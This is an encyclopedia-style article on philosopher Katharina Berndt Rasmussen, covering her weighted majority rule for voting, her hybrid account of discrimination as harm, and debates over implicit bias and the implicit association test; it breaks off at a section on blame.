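# Katharina Berndt Rasmussen, philosopher of democracy and discrimination

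## Education, research posts and the thesis on weighted voting

Katharina Berndt Rasmussen is a philosopher in Stockholm who works on democracy, discrimination and implicit bias (roughly, prejudices that are activated automatically and may conflict with a person's sincere beliefs). Her field is practical philosophy, the Swedish academic term for ethics, political philosophy and related subjects. Her institutions now list her as Katharina Berndt, though most of her publications use the longer name. In July 2026 the Institute for Futures Studies listed her as a Senior Lecturer at Stockholm University's Department of Philosophy and an affiliated researcher at the institute. She is also main editor of *Tidskrift för politisk filosofi*, a Swedish journal of political philosophy, where she started as an editorial assistant in 2008.

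Berndt Rasmussen's *Academic CV*, whose entries run to 2018, lists German as her mother tongue. It shows that she first attended university in Greifswald, Germany, where she studied philosophy, psychology, Scandinavian studies and Latin from 1998 to 2000. In January 2001 she moved to Stockholm University, where she took a master's degree in practical philosophy in 2006 and began a doctorate the next month. Her supervisors were Gustaf Arrhenius, now director of the Institute for Futures Studies, and Folke Tersman. She made research visits to Paris in 2009, Oxford in 2010 and Berlin in 2012. She defended her thesis in September 2013, and it won the association Högskoleföreningen's prize for the best humanities dissertation at the university that year.

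After a month as a postdoctoral researcher at the university, she joined the institute in April 2015. In Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), the institute describes itself as an independent foundation that is funded by government contributions and external grants and does interdisciplinary research on questions about the future. She worked there in a research theme on discrimination, sexism and racism, which she led with the sociologist Moa Bursell from September 2017. From September 2015 to December 2017 she was also part of a project on the concept of harm at Uppsala University, led by Jens Johansson. In 2016 she and Åsa Burman won 500,000 kronor from the Jane and Dan Olson Foundation to study responsibility for discrimination that stems from implicit bias. She spent December 2017 at the Australian National University in Canberra, and in January 2018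 she joined Arrhenius's programme on climate ethics and future generations.

### The weighted majority rule

Berndt Rasmussen's thesis, *Democracy and the Common Good* (2013), starts from familiar complaints about majority voting. In 2006 the City of Stockholm held a referendum on a permanent congestion tax, and about 53 per cent voted yes. People in the surrounding municipalities had no say in it, though many of them regularly drove into the city. Fourteen of those municipalities held their own referendums, in which about 60 per cent voted no. Pooling all the votes would have produced a majority of about 52.5 per cent against the tax. The thesis also describes an imaginary pub whose customers vote on three questions: whether the only screen shows golf or football, whether to charge an entrance fee in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. A third of the customers desperately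 want football, another third strictly oppose fees, and the last third are allergic to smoke. On each question the other two thirds mildly prefer the opposite and win, so the pub ends up with golf, a fee and smoke, and nobody comes.

Some people with much to lose had no vote in the referendum, and in the pub the vote of someone with much to lose counted no more than the vote of someone who hardly cared. The weighted majority rule is meant to fix both problems by giving each voter a number of votes in proportion to her stake, which is how much better or worse off she would be under one option than under the other.

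Suppose three people must choose between X and Y. Two of them would each gain 1 unit of well-being from X, and the third would gain 5 from Y. Under one person, one vote, X wins by two to one, and the group gains 2 units instead of 5. Under the weighted majority rule, the first two voters have 1 vote each and the third has 5, so Y wins by five to two. In Berndt Rasmussen's own example, Abby and Beth would slightly prefer to eat at a restaurant, but their friend Charlie is nearly broke and has three times as much at stake, so they eat at home. A voter must cast all her votes for the same option, and a person who would fare equally well either way gets none.

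The rule was not her invention. She takes it, along with the proof of its main property, from the economist Marc Fleurbaey and from a paper he wrote with the philosopher Harry Brighouse. The proof is short. Let x be a person's well-being under X and y her well-being under Y. The size of the difference x − y is her stake. If she votes for whatever is better for her, the sign of x − y settles which way her votes go. With one vote per unit of stake, each person therefore adds exactly x − y to X's lead, a negative amount if she gains from Y. Adding everybody up gives:

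votes for X − votes for Y = total well-being under X − total well-being under Y

In the example, both sides come to −3. X wins if its total is higher and loses if it is lower. The vote is tied only when the totals are equal, so a coin toss does no harm.

The weighted majority rule violates independence, one of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a complete and consistent collective ranking can meet a short list of plausible conditions. Independence requires that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Under the weighted majority rule, raising Charlie's stake changes the outcome of the dinner vote even though nobody's ranking has changed. Berndt Rasmussen accepts this violation on the ground that the condition should exclude irrelevant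 information and the size of a stake is relevant.

### Relaxing the conditions

The proof assumes that there are two options, that the stakes are measured correctly, and that all voters turn out and vote in their own interest. It also assumes that total well-being is the measure of the common good, which is the value of an outcome for everyone affected. Most of the thesis is about which of these assumptions can be dropped.

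The criterion of the common good is the easiest part to change. Some philosophers hold that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. To reflect this view, Berndt Rasmussen follows Brighouse and Fleurbaey and calculates stakes after applying to well-being a function that flattens out as well-being rises. If the function is the square root, a rise from 1 to 4 counts as the same stake as a rise from 16 to 25. If the criterion is how many people have enough, a person has a stake only if the decision moves her across the threshold, and all such stakes are equal. If the criterion is how well the worst off fare, only they get votes. She also adjusts stakes to protect rights. A suitor may have a very large stake in whether a woman marries him, but if being outvoted would violate her autonomy, his stake is void and only she votes.

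The proof works the same way in each case because the definition of a stake already includes the chosen criterion. This makes the result very general, but it also means that whoever assigns the votes must decide what the common good is before anyone votes.

Berndt Rasmussen next drops the assumption that voters are self-interested. If the better option wins when everyone votes selfishly, then a voter who switches to voting for the common good either leaves her votes where they were or moves them to the option that was already winning. The same holds for each further voter who switches, until nobody votes selfishly. So the better option wins with any mixture of selfish and public-spirited voters. Berndt Rasmussen credits the outline of this argument to a conversation with Fleurbaey, or a letter from him, in May 2009, the month of her Paris visit.

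Voting from other motives, even kind ones, can make the result worse for the group. If the third voter in the example generously votes for what the other two want, X wins by seven votes to nil and the group gains 2 instead of 5. Voting for the good of one's family can do similar damage. But with two options, a voter whose interest conflicts with the common good must vote either for her own interest or for the common good. So only people on the side with the larger total stake can upset the outcome, and only when their votes are decisive.

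The philosopher Jonathan Wolff had argued that mixed motives alone could lead a majority to choose the wrong option. In his example, 40 per cent of a group gain from one option and vote for it. The other 60 per cent vote for what they believe is the common good, but a fifth of them mistakenly vote for the first option, which wins with 52 per cent. Berndt Rasmussen reruns the case with purely selfish voters, a fifth of the larger group again mistaken, and gets the same 52 per cent, so the wrong result comes from the mistakes rather than the mixed motives.

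To examine how much voter error the rule can tolerate, she turns to the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups that vote on a question with a right answer. If each voter is right with a probability above one half, and the voters err independently, then the majority in a large group is almost certainly right. At a probability of 0.6, three voters reach the right answer about 65 per cent of the time and 101 voters about 98 per cent. Selfish voters each judge a different question, whether an option is in their own interest, but with equal stakes this matters less than one would expect. Suppose 60 per cent of voters gain from option X and each voter has a 0.6 chance of recognising her own interest. The chance that an average voter backs X is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. Since this is above one half, a big enough electorate will almost certainly choose X.

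Unequal stakes, the case the rule was designed for, are harder to analyze. All the votes in one person's bundle go the same way, so they are not independent. When one voter holds five votes out of seven, the outcome is exactly as reliable as she is. Berndt Rasmussen can still prove that a large number of votes will almost certainly produce the correct outcome if the average correlation between them is low enough. She adds that shared sources of information may make the correlation too high, and that a stronger result will require better theorems.

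With more than two options, the rule can compare them in pairs. The option with the greater total well-being wins each pair, so the rule avoids cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But this holds only if people vote sincerely on every pair. Voters who consider the whole agenda may do better by trading votes, or by voting against their real preference on one pair to influence another. Berndt Rasmussen shows that such trades can break down when everyone knows which decision comes last, since each party then gains by breaking the bargain. Under uncertainty, the trades may hold. She concedes that the case for the rule with many options is "somewhat less compelling" than one could have hoped, and thinks the pub's customers would probably notice that they could trade.

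### Who measures the stakes

The argument so far assumes that the stakes are known, but in practice a planner or institution would have to assess them. This invites the objection that a planner who knows everyone's stakes could add them up and skip the vote. Berndt Rasmussen replies, with Brighouse and Fleurbaey, that a stake has a size but no direction. A planner may know that a new building matters far more to its neighbours than to the rest of the city without knowing which of them want it, so a vote is still needed to find out. The reply is logically correct, but it has less force where the evidence for the size of a stake also shows which option the person favours. For example, someone who has worked out what a toll will cost a commuter each month has little need to ask whether she supports it.

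People disagree about what well-being is, so it is unclear what to measure, and a vote on the definition would itself have to be weighted by stakes. Berndt Rasmussen grants the difficulty but replies that every distribution of votes faces it. The Stockholm referendum also rested on a judgment about who was affected enough to vote, though nobody had to defend that judgment. She thinks rough agreement on what usually makes lives go well, such as health, education and income, would give a planner some guidance. Where people live, what work they do and how much money they have could serve as proxies. If only estimates are available, votes in proportion to expected stakes still maximise expected well-being, a result she takes from Fleurbaey.

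She also cites an experiment by Dimdins and colleagues (2011), in which participants ranked voting schemes for a disputed construction project in a city. They preferred schemes that gave more votes to residents with more at stake. However, the finding depends on participants accepting the experimenters' description of the stakes, which people outside the laboratory would dispute.

Voters would also have good reason to exaggerate their stakes. Berndt Rasmussen answers that they need not be the final judges of those stakes, because social scientists can estimate how a policy typically affects groups such as the unemployed or small business owners. She also mentions schemes in which people reveal their stakes by buying extra votes or by filling in deliberately slow ballots to get them. These schemes work only if everyone values money or time equally, which rich and poor people plainly do not.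 She then sets measurement aside and studies how the rule performs when the stakes are correctly identified.

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) later took up the part she left open, designing a proof-of-concept mechanism for the case where stakes are completely unknown. It links several elections so that how people vote reveals how much each one matters to them, and it limits how far each result can fall short of the best total.

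The objection from political equality is deeper because it would stand even if stakes could be measured perfectly. Many people take democracy to mean one person, one vote. Berndt Rasmussen replies that the rule treats every unit of stake equally, lets a majority of stakes prevail, and reduces to ordinary majority rule when stakes are equal. She points to weighted votes that people already accept, among shareholders and, when she wrote, in the EU Council of Ministers, where Germany had 29 votes and Malta three. These are weak precedents, since a minister's 29 votes represent many citizens, whereas the rule would give one citizen more votes than her neighbour.

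Berndt Rasmussen gives a better answer in the appendix, where she asks whether a selfish person could accept the rule. The political scientist Douglas Rae had imagined someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which decisions will come up or which side she will be on. If she wants to be outvoted as seldom as possible, simple majority rule serves her as well as any other. But everyone minds some defeats more than others. Berndt Rasmussen therefore assumes that the chooser minds each defeat in proportion to what she loses, applies Rae's reasoning to units of stake instead of persons, and arrives at the weighted majority rule. Each person thus has a reason to agree in advance to have fewer votes on some decisions and more on others. The argument will not persuade those who value an equal vote as a public sign of equal standing, whatever its outcomes. Berndt Rasmussen, who bases her case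 for the rule on outcomes, notes that view but does not try to refute it.

### Who should have a vote

A rule that gives votes to everyone with a stake, and to nobody else, also fixes the electorate. It therefore answers what theorists call the boundary problem: who should be entitled to take part in which democratic decision? Arrhenius led a project on the question at the institute from 2016 to 2021, and Berndt Rasmussen took part. As Bowman explains in the preface to the project's papers, most theorists defend one of two principles. The all-affected principle would include everyone whom a decision relevantly affects, and the all-subjected principle everyone who must live under the resulting law. Commuters from outside Stockholm had a claim under the first of these, and Arrhenius has used their exclusion to introduce the problem in a TEDx talk, *Who Decides who Gets to Decide?*

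The weighted majority rule is a graded version of the all-affected principle and shares its radical consequences. Berndt Rasmussen allows in the thesis that the electorate for some decisions could be all human beings. Robert Goodin, another contributor to the project, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that drawing electorates on a map made sense when people mostly affected their neighbours, but that changed conditions now favour extending votes across borders. Berndt Rasmussen's own contribution, *The Rae-Taylor Theorem and the Weighted Majority Rule*, returns to the appendix of her thesis and reconciles two theorems that seem to contradict each other, one about the best voting rule for an individual and the other about the best rule for a group.

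Future people are the hardest case for any principle of this kind because they cannot vote but may have more at stake in climate policy than anyone alive. In the thesis, Berndt Rasmussen classes them with young children, animals and the comatose. They all hold stakes but cannot vote, so the proof, which requires every stakeholder to vote, does not apply. She mentions Arrhenius's suggestion that representatives could vote on their behalf but does not develop it. In later research, described on her older Stockholm University profile page, *Katharina Berndt Rasmussen*, she asks whether the principles that justify democracy make it "irrevocably biased toward the present" or could instead help it deal with the climate crisis.

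Representatives would not remove every difficulty, because large policies change who meets whom and when children are conceived, and so which people will exist. Someone who owes her existence to a bad policy cannot complain that a better one would have improved her life, because she would not have been born under the better one. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Berndt Rasmussen spoke about its place in democratic theory at the institute's workshop *Democracy and Future Generations* (2020). *Asymmetry and Non-Identity* (2019), which she wrote with Per Algander, discusses its ethics. When the possible people would all have bad lives, it seems clear that one ought to create the one who would be better off. Some philosophers deny that this holds when all the lives would be good, and Algander and Berndt Rasmussen argue against treating the two cases differently.

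The problem for weighted voting arises from the definition of a stake, which compares how one person fares under two options. The thesis covers only choices in which the same people exist either way. A person who will exist under only one option has no second level of well-being to compare with the first, so the rule as it stands does not determine how many votes her representative should cast.

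## Discrimination as harm

In Berndt Rasmussen's theory of voting, a person's stake is the difference between how well she would fare under two options. On the usual definition of harm, which uses the same kind of comparison, an act harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been without it. Berndt Rasmussen's *Harm and Discrimination* (2018), published in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, applies this counterfactual comparison to discrimination. She defends a harm-based account, on which wrongful discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off. But she argues that the usual concept of harm must change before the account can work.

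Berndt Rasmussen notes that lawyers, doctors and the general public seem to worry about the harm discrimination does, while most philosophers who write about its wrongness do not focus on harm. The harm-based account has two main rivals. According to disrespect accounts, discrimination is wrong because the discriminator fails to recognise the victim as a moral equal. According to objective-meaning accounts, it is wrong because the act expresses something demeaning about the victim, whatever the discriminator thinks or intends.

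### The account she revises

Berndt Rasmussen starts from the theory in Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's book *Born Free and Equal* (2014). The theory defines discrimination and gives a condition that explains why discrimination is wrong, when it is wrong.

The definition has three core conditions. Suppose an employer turns down one applicant and hires another. He discriminates against the first if she has some property that the second lacks (or he believes so), if he treats her worse than he treats or would treat the second, and if he does so because of that property. For group discrimination, the property must be membership of a socially salient group, one that affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life. Groups defined by race, sex or religion qualify, but those defined by eye colour do not. Lippert-Rasmussen also requires the act to belong to a widespread pattern that makes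 it harmful or disrespectful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry explains, this makes the label "discrimination" a good but fallible sign that an act is wrong.

According to the harm condition, discrimination is wrong, when it is, because people are worse off than they would have been "in some suitable alternative situation" without it. Lippert-Rasmussen combines this with the view that harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off and do not deserve to be. This helps him distinguish ordinary discrimination from affirmative action, which usually burdens people who are better off.

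The definition of discrimination compares two people, whereas the harm condition compares two situations of the same person. Berndt Rasmussen's revised account explains the wrong entirely by the second kind of comparison, between the actual well-being of the discriminatee (the person discriminated against) and her well-being in the relevant counterfactual situation. Comparisons between people can still serve as evidence. If an employer fires a woman for being a woman and never fires men, his treatment of the men indicates how he would have treated her had she been a man. The comparison need not be with an actual colleague, since an employer can also discriminate in a workplace that employs only women. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition allows for this by including how the employer *would* treat someone else. But a harm-based account also has to identify what the woman herself has lost, and facts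 about other people cannot establish that.

The phrase "some suitable alternative situation" also needs to be made precise. For the fired woman, the natural choice is a situation in which the employer treats her as he would have treated a man. Even this can be hard to specify, as the philosopher Lily Hu shows with a case of sexual harassment. A boss fires a woman for refusing his advances. If we imagine a man in her place and suppose the boss is also attracted to him, the man loses his job too, so her sex seems to have made no difference. If we suppose the boss is attracted only to women, the man keeps his job. We can't choose between these suppositions without already having a view on whether such harassment is sex discrimination. Hu criticizes the use of counterfactuals to define discrimination, but anyone who uses them to measure its harm must make the same choice.

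### A hiring case, and why the simple test fails

Suppose Sara's well-being will be 10 if she gets a job and 6 if she does not. The employer rejects her because she is a woman and would have hired a man with the same record. Her actual level is 6 and her counterfactual level is 10, so the discrimination harms her by 4 units. The well-being of the man who gets the job does not affect this figure. The harm creates a presumption that the employer acted wrongly, though other considerations might defeat it.

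Now suppose that two employers run the workplace together and both must approve every appointment. The first rejects Sara because she is a woman. Had he approved her, the second would have rejected her for the same reason. On the simple test, the first employer has not harmed Sara, because her well-being is 6 and would still have been 6 had he treated her fairly. Nor has the second employer, who never had to decide. Yet prejudice has kept Sara out of a job worth 4 units of well-being to her.

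One remedy, which Lippert-Rasmussen considers, is to compare the actual situation with one in which the discriminatory act does not take place and nobody else discriminates afterwards. The second employer would then have approved Sara, her level would have been 10, and the harm is again 4. But this solution depends on the order of events. If the second employer has already vetoed Sara when the first votes against her, removing all later discrimination does not get her the job. Her level is again 6 in both situations, though the first employer's conduct is no better than before.

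Berndt Rasmussen traces such failures to the orthodox concept of harm, which is comparative, counterfactual and welfarist. It defines harm only by comparing a person's well-being with what it would otherwise have been. She considers dropping either of the first two features and argues that the alternatives have other problems and do not fit discrimination well. Sara, for example, may be unharmed if harming someone means putting her in a condition that is bad in itself, such as pain, since a life at level 6 can be perfectly good. She is also unharmed if harm means a decline from an earlier condition, because she did not have the job before she applied.

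Berndt Rasmussen therefore proposes a hybrid concept of harm, partly welfarist and partly not, which keeps the counterfactual comparison but compares ways of being treated instead of levels of well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her proposal is that being the object of a bad motive or negative attitude can itself be a non-welfarist harm. When one employer decides alone, Sara suffers both kinds of harm, because she loses 4 units of well-being and the employer holds her sex against her. When the second employer would have rejected her anyway, the first does not affect her well-being, but he still treats her worse than he would have without the prejudice. On the hybrid concept he has harmed her, which restores the presumption that he acted wrongly.

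This works only if the comparison is limited to the first employer's conduct. If it included everything that happens to Sara, each situation would contain one sexist rejection and there would be no difference between them. The limit is reasonable if the aim is to explain what was wrong with his act. But the harm he does then no longer measures how much his act has set back her life. And when both the prejudice and the loss of 4 are present, units of well-being don't show how much the prejudice adds.

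### Discrimination that makes nobody worse off

In *Harmless Discrimination*, Slavny and Parr (2015) deny that discrimination must be harmful to be wrong. They criticize Lippert-Rasmussen's version of the harm-based account, beginning with one of his cases. In the 1930s, the head of a German university discriminates against a Jewish employee, who is forced to emigrate to the United States and ends up much better off there. A defender of the harm-based account can reply that the good outcome was a coincidence the head had no reason to expect, that the act contributed to a practice that did enormous harm, and that the man would have suffered further wrongs had he stayed.

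Slavny and Parr construct a case to which none of these replies applies. Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, rejects applicants with dark skin because she does not want them around. She believes it would be wrong to harm them, so she uses her connections to get each of them a place at Oxford that they would not otherwise have received. The applicants are indifferent between the universities, and nobody else loses a place. Helen hides her motives, so her actions do not encourage racism elsewhere. If an applicant would be at level 10 at either university, the comparison is between 10 and 10, and no change of baseline produces a loss.

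To meet the objection that losing the Cambridge place was a harm for which Oxford compensated, Slavny and Parr vary the case so that Helen leaves the Cambridge applications alone and gives the applicants the option of Oxford as well. They also imagine a man who votes against a job candidate because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. In another case, a teacher who hands out unjustified detentions spares pupils from ethnic minorities because she dislikes their company. Slavny and Parr judge all these acts wrong and conclude that discrimination can be wrong without being harmful. They add that even when discrimination is harmful, the harm does not fully explain why it is wrong. Had Helen rejected the applicants without finding them places at Oxford, her conduct would have been worse, but part of what was wrong with it would have been the same.

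Some defenders of the harm-based account deny that harmless acts of this kind are wrong. Richard Arneson gives the example of a man who angrily sticks pins in a Justin Bieber doll, knowing it will not affect the singer. The man may be foolish, but it is hard to believe that he has done anything wrong. In *No Disrespect*, Thomsen (2023) also argues that our intuitions about harmless discrimination can be explained without the disrespect account. On one view he develops, disrespect bears on the agent's character and blameworthiness, which leaves open whether the act was wrong.

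In *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, Parr agrees with Arneson about the doll. He replies that bad intentions can make a discriminatory act wrong only if the act has some chance of affecting its target, though the effect need not be harmful. In his example, a law firm that does not want Hispanic colleagues accepts Marta's application but arranges a better offer from her first-choice employer. The firm affects Marta, so its motives can make its conduct wrong even though she gains. The new condition distinguishes Marta's case from the doll's, but it also seems to imply that bad intentions cannot make the racist voter's act in the earlier article wrong, because that vote has no chance of affecting the outcome.

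Berndt Rasmussen can accept that Helen acts wrongly, since the applicants are objects of a negative attitude and the hybrid concept can count this as a harm. The same goes for the candidate whom the racist voter opposes. The teacher is a less convincing counterexample. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination requires worse treatment, but the pupils she spares escape an unjustified punishment, so it is doubtful that she discriminates against them.

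Slavny and Parr had considered broader concepts of harm that would include affronts to a person's dignity. They objected that a defender who stretches the concept this far answers opposing views "simply by colonising them". Introducing a non-welfarist harm just to deal with these cases may also seem ad hoc. Berndt Rasmussen has a good answer to this second worry. Philosophers have made similar proposals in other debates about harm, and she presents discrimination as further support for a concept that is useful elsewhere.

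The charge of colonising is harder to answer, because Berndt Rasmussen must cite the same attitude as a disrespect theorist to explain what is wrong with Helen's conduct. The two accounts still differ over cases without a bad attitude. For example, an employer might require all staff to be at least 5 feet 10 inches tall without thinking about sex. The rule would exclude far more women than men. This is indirect discrimination, in which a rule disadvantages a group without singling it out. A harm theorist can object to the women's losses directly, while a disrespect theorist must find some fault in how the employer deliberated, such as negligence towards women's interests.

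### Comparisons between people and discriminatory killing

Shu Ishida also defends a harm-based account, but gives comparisons between people a larger role than Berndt Rasmussen does. Ishida uses them to determine whether an act is discrimination, and uses comparisons within one person's life to determine whether it is wrong. Both philosophers measure the wrong by what happens to the discriminatee, and their remaining disagreement is about which acts count as discrimination. Berndt Rasmussen's best reply is the case of the workplace with no men, where the way the employer would treat a man matters because of what it reveals about his treatment of the woman.

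They differ more over harmless cases. Ishida keeps harm within well-being by arguing that discrimination frustrates a reasonable preference not to suffer it, so Helen's applicants are worse off in one respect after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that this explanation is circular if the preference is reasonable because discrimination is harmful, and that if the preference is reasonable for some other reason, that reason explains the wrong. Sara's case is also difficult for Ishida, because she would have suffered discrimination from the second employer whatever the first one did, and a general preference not to suffer it is frustrated either way. Ishida would need a preference about each person's conduct, just as Berndt Rasmussen needs a comparison limited to one employer.

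Bengtson raises a different problem in *Is Discrimination Harmful?*. In the example, Gunner wants to kill someone and sees a Black person and a white person. He shoots the Black person, whom he believes to be morally inferior because of race. The victim dies instantly and painlessly, and nobody else suffers or ever finds out. Killing a person chosen by a coin toss would also have been wrong, but Bengtson thinks the discrimination adds to the wrong or makes the act wrong in a further way. The harm-based account must therefore explain how the discrimination made the victim worse off, even though the victim no longer exists after the shot.

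The most common answer in the philosophy of death is that dying harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had. Bengtson replies that the victim might have had a life not worth living, or that a truck might have killed the victim moments later. Another answer is that the shot frustrated the victim's preference not to suffer discrimination. Bengtson objects that this answer would commit the harm-based account to harm after death, which is metaphysically controversial, and that an unusual victim might have preferred to be shot. Disrespect and objective-meaning accounts avoid these difficulties because they are based on Gunner's belief or on what his act expresses.

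Bengtson criticises the general formula about a "suitable alternative situation". He cites Berndt Rasmussen on how hard it is to specify that situation without being arbitrary, but he does not discuss her hybrid concept. The truck plays the same part as Sara's second employer, so much of the difficulty is the counterfactual problem that Berndt Rasmussen set out to solve. Suppose that the victim's remaining life was worth 40 units. A fair coin toss would have left an even chance of survival and an expected loss of 20, so choosing by race added another 20. If the truck was coming anyway, both losses are close to zero, and comparing well-being no longer explains the added wrong. The hybrid concept still can, because Gunner holds the victim's race against them while they are alive, which is worse treatment than he would have given them without the prejudice. This explanation does not require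 harm after death, though it again relies on the attitude that disrespect theorists emphasise.

### A related problem about future people

The non-identity problem, which troubles weighted voting, also defeats the usual test of harm. Suppose one policy leads to the birth of a child with well-being 6, while another would have led to the birth of a different child with well-being 10. The difference is 4, as it was for Sara, but nobody has lost those 4 units. Berndt Rasmussen's hybrid concept alone does not settle this case, since the child at level 6 would not have existed under the other policy and so would have received no treatment. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Harm and Discrimination* project page lists her paper with Per Algander on the non-identity problem, *Asymmetry and Non-Identity*, alongside her article on discrimination. One of the project's questions is how an account of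 harm that fits discrimination relates to the accounts that philosophers and lawyers use elsewhere.

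## Implicit bias, responsibility and social norms

The employers who turn Sara down hold her sex against her, but other people discriminate even though they sincerely reject prejudice. *Individual and collective responsibility for discrimination from implicit bias*, the Institute for Futures Studies' page for Berndt Rasmussen's project with Åsa Burman, describes an imaginary recruiter called Linda. She is a convinced anti-racist, yet she discriminates against ethnic minorities when she hires. Implicit bias could explain why. In *Människans mörka materia* ("Humanity's Dark Matter"), Berndt Rasmussen and Burman (2019) define it as mostly unconscious processes that influence how someone perceives, judges and treats members of certain social groups.

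### What the test measures

The best-known evidence for such processes comes from the implicit association test (IAT), a sorting task on a computer. People have completed it more than forty million times on the research website Project Implicit, according to *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024). In the gender and science version, words such as "mother", "history" and "astronomy" appear one at a time, and the participant presses one of two keys as quickly as possible. In one round, the first key means "man or science" and the second "woman or humanities". In another, the keys mean "man or humanities" and "woman or science". Most participants are faster and more accurate with the first pairing, which researchers take as a sign that these participants associate men with science. The race version uses faces and pleasant or unpleasant words.

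The usual score, D, is based on response times:

D = (average time with one pairing − average time with the other) ÷ standard deviation of the person's response times

Someone whose response times average 900 milliseconds with one pairing and 760 with the other, and have a standard deviation of 400, scores 0.35. On the race test, Project Implicit used to call a score of 0.15 a weak bias, 0.35 moderate and 0.65 strong.

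Berndt Rasmussen and Burman took both tests. Each of them showed a moderate association between men and science and a moderate preference for light-skinned people, which upset them because they are convinced feminists and anti-racists. About 72 per cent of nearly 300,000 results on the gender test showed the same association, and 65 per cent of about 123,000 results on the race test showed the same preference.

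However, an individual's IAT result is very imprecise. In *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, Cummins and Hussey (2025) repeatedly resampled each participant's responses to see how much the score could vary by chance. A "moderate" race score of 0.35 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.68, so the person might have almost no bias or a strong one. A score of zero was compatible with a moderate bias in either direction. The IAT was more precise than the other five implicit measures they examined. Project Implicit has since changed the feedback it gives.

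Averages over large groups can be much steadier than individual scores. Hehman, Calanchini and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing Construct Validity Evidence for Regional Measures*, cite studies in which the same people took the race test twice. Their two scores correlated at only 0.31 to 0.45, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. When Hehman and colleagues averaged the scores of white respondents in each American state, the averages correlated at 0.69 from one year to the next, because random errors in individual scores largely cancel out. But this takes a great many people. The states had about 28,700 white respondents each over 13 years, and when the researchers kept only about a sixth of them, the correlation fell to 0.21. For counties it was close to zero even in the full sample, lower than for individuals.

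Psychologists disagree about why averages do better. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg proposed that implicit bias is mainly a feature of situations, so a state's average reflects the conditions its people live in. *The Bias of Individuals in Crowds*, a reply to their work, defends the simpler view that bias is a trait of individuals and that the test measures it with a lot of error. Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai (2023) support the simpler view in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*. They got steadier individual scores by giving people the same test several times, but repeating the test would also average out the effects of temporary situations.

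Even a reliable score might be a poor predictor of someone's behaviour. In Axt, Connor and colleagues' *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), researchers with opposing views jointly tested whether indirect measures predict discrimination among white Americans. According to Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a critique of an earlier version of the study, people one standard deviation higher in implicit bias were about 0.16 standard deviations higher in discriminatory behaviour on laboratory-style tasks. The critique also questions whether the study measured something distinct from people's openly stated attitudes. The study's estimate of implicit bias came mostly from two nearly identical versions of the IAT. Its model put the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes at 0.41, but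 under one alternative set of assumptions it rises to about 0.74.

Berndt Rasmussen and Burman were already cautious about implicit bias in 2019. They compare it to dark matter, which astronomers inferred from the unexpectedly fast rotation of the outer stars in some galaxies. With implicit bias, too, something seems to be affecting behaviour, but nobody has a good account of what it is. They also note that test scores may reflect inequality in the surrounding society instead of causing it.

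Berndt Rasmussen and Burman nevertheless think that weak biases could matter a great deal in aggregate. They cite a simulation by Richard Martell and colleagues in which a company overrates men's performance by as little as 1 or 5 per cent. Men come to dominate its upper levels, even though the sexes start out equal, because the disadvantage to women compounds with each promotion. In a simplified calculation, if a woman's chance of promotion is 95 per cent of a man's at each of ten steps, her chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of his. Berndt Rasmussen and Burman acknowledge that such models work equally well if the bias is explicit. The models therefore show that a small bias could produce a large inequality, but not whether implicit bias is the cause.

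### Can it be discrimination?

Berndt Rasmussen and Burman imagine that one of them marks exams and gives lower marks to students whose names do not sound Swedish, although she is convinced that they are as clever and hard-working as the others. Without her implicit bias, the two groups would have received the same marks. This seems to fit Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, which does not require her to know what she is doing.

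It is less clear what kind of discrimination this is. The examiner treats students worse because of their group, as in direct discrimination. But she means to apply one standard to everybody, which makes the case look more like indirect discrimination, such as the height rule for staff. At a symposium on Lippert-Rasmussen's book, the philosopher Jules Holroyd discussed the problem that implicit bias poses for analyses of direct discrimination (Holroyd 2015, *Implicit Bias and Analyses of Discrimination*).

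In *Implicit Bias and Discrimination*, Berndt Rasmussen (2020) revises the theory to make space for such cases. She considers two ways of distinguishing direct from indirect discrimination, which together yield four forms. An act can be direct by one distinction and indirect by the other, so the examiner's conduct need not fit a single category. She concludes that her scheme provides "some room" for discrimination from implicit bias.

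She also responds to four challenges, which she calls metaphysical, moral insignificance, causal connection and irreducibly collective bias. These match difficulties discussed in her article with Burman. Philosophers disagree about what sort of mental state an implicit bias is. Some biased behaviour, such as avoiding eye contact or choosing a chair slightly further away, seems too trivial to condemn. The link between test scores and discrimination is weak. Some inequalities become visible only across many people's decisions.

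The disagreement about what implicit biases are matters for Berndt Rasmussen's own theory of harm. Tamar Gendler holds that they are "aliefs", automatic bundles of a perception, a feeling and an impulse to act, like the one that makes a cinema audience scream at *Psycho* while knowing that it is safe. Eric Mandelbaum thinks they are closer to unconscious beliefs, since rational argument appears to change them. Berndt Rasmussen and Burman suspend judgment. But the hybrid concept of harm covers negative attitudes, and an unconscious belief that students with foreign names are less able seems to be such an attitude. If the examiner has only a habit of association, it is harder to say that the students suffer any harm beyond the lower marks.

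### Blame for biased acts

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues against blaming people for implicit biases that they are unaware of and have only because they live in a sexist culture. She adds that even people who learn they are probably biased cannot immediately control their biases. Berndt Rasmussen and Burman divide her case into arguments from awareness, origin and control, and assess each using Holroyd's replies.

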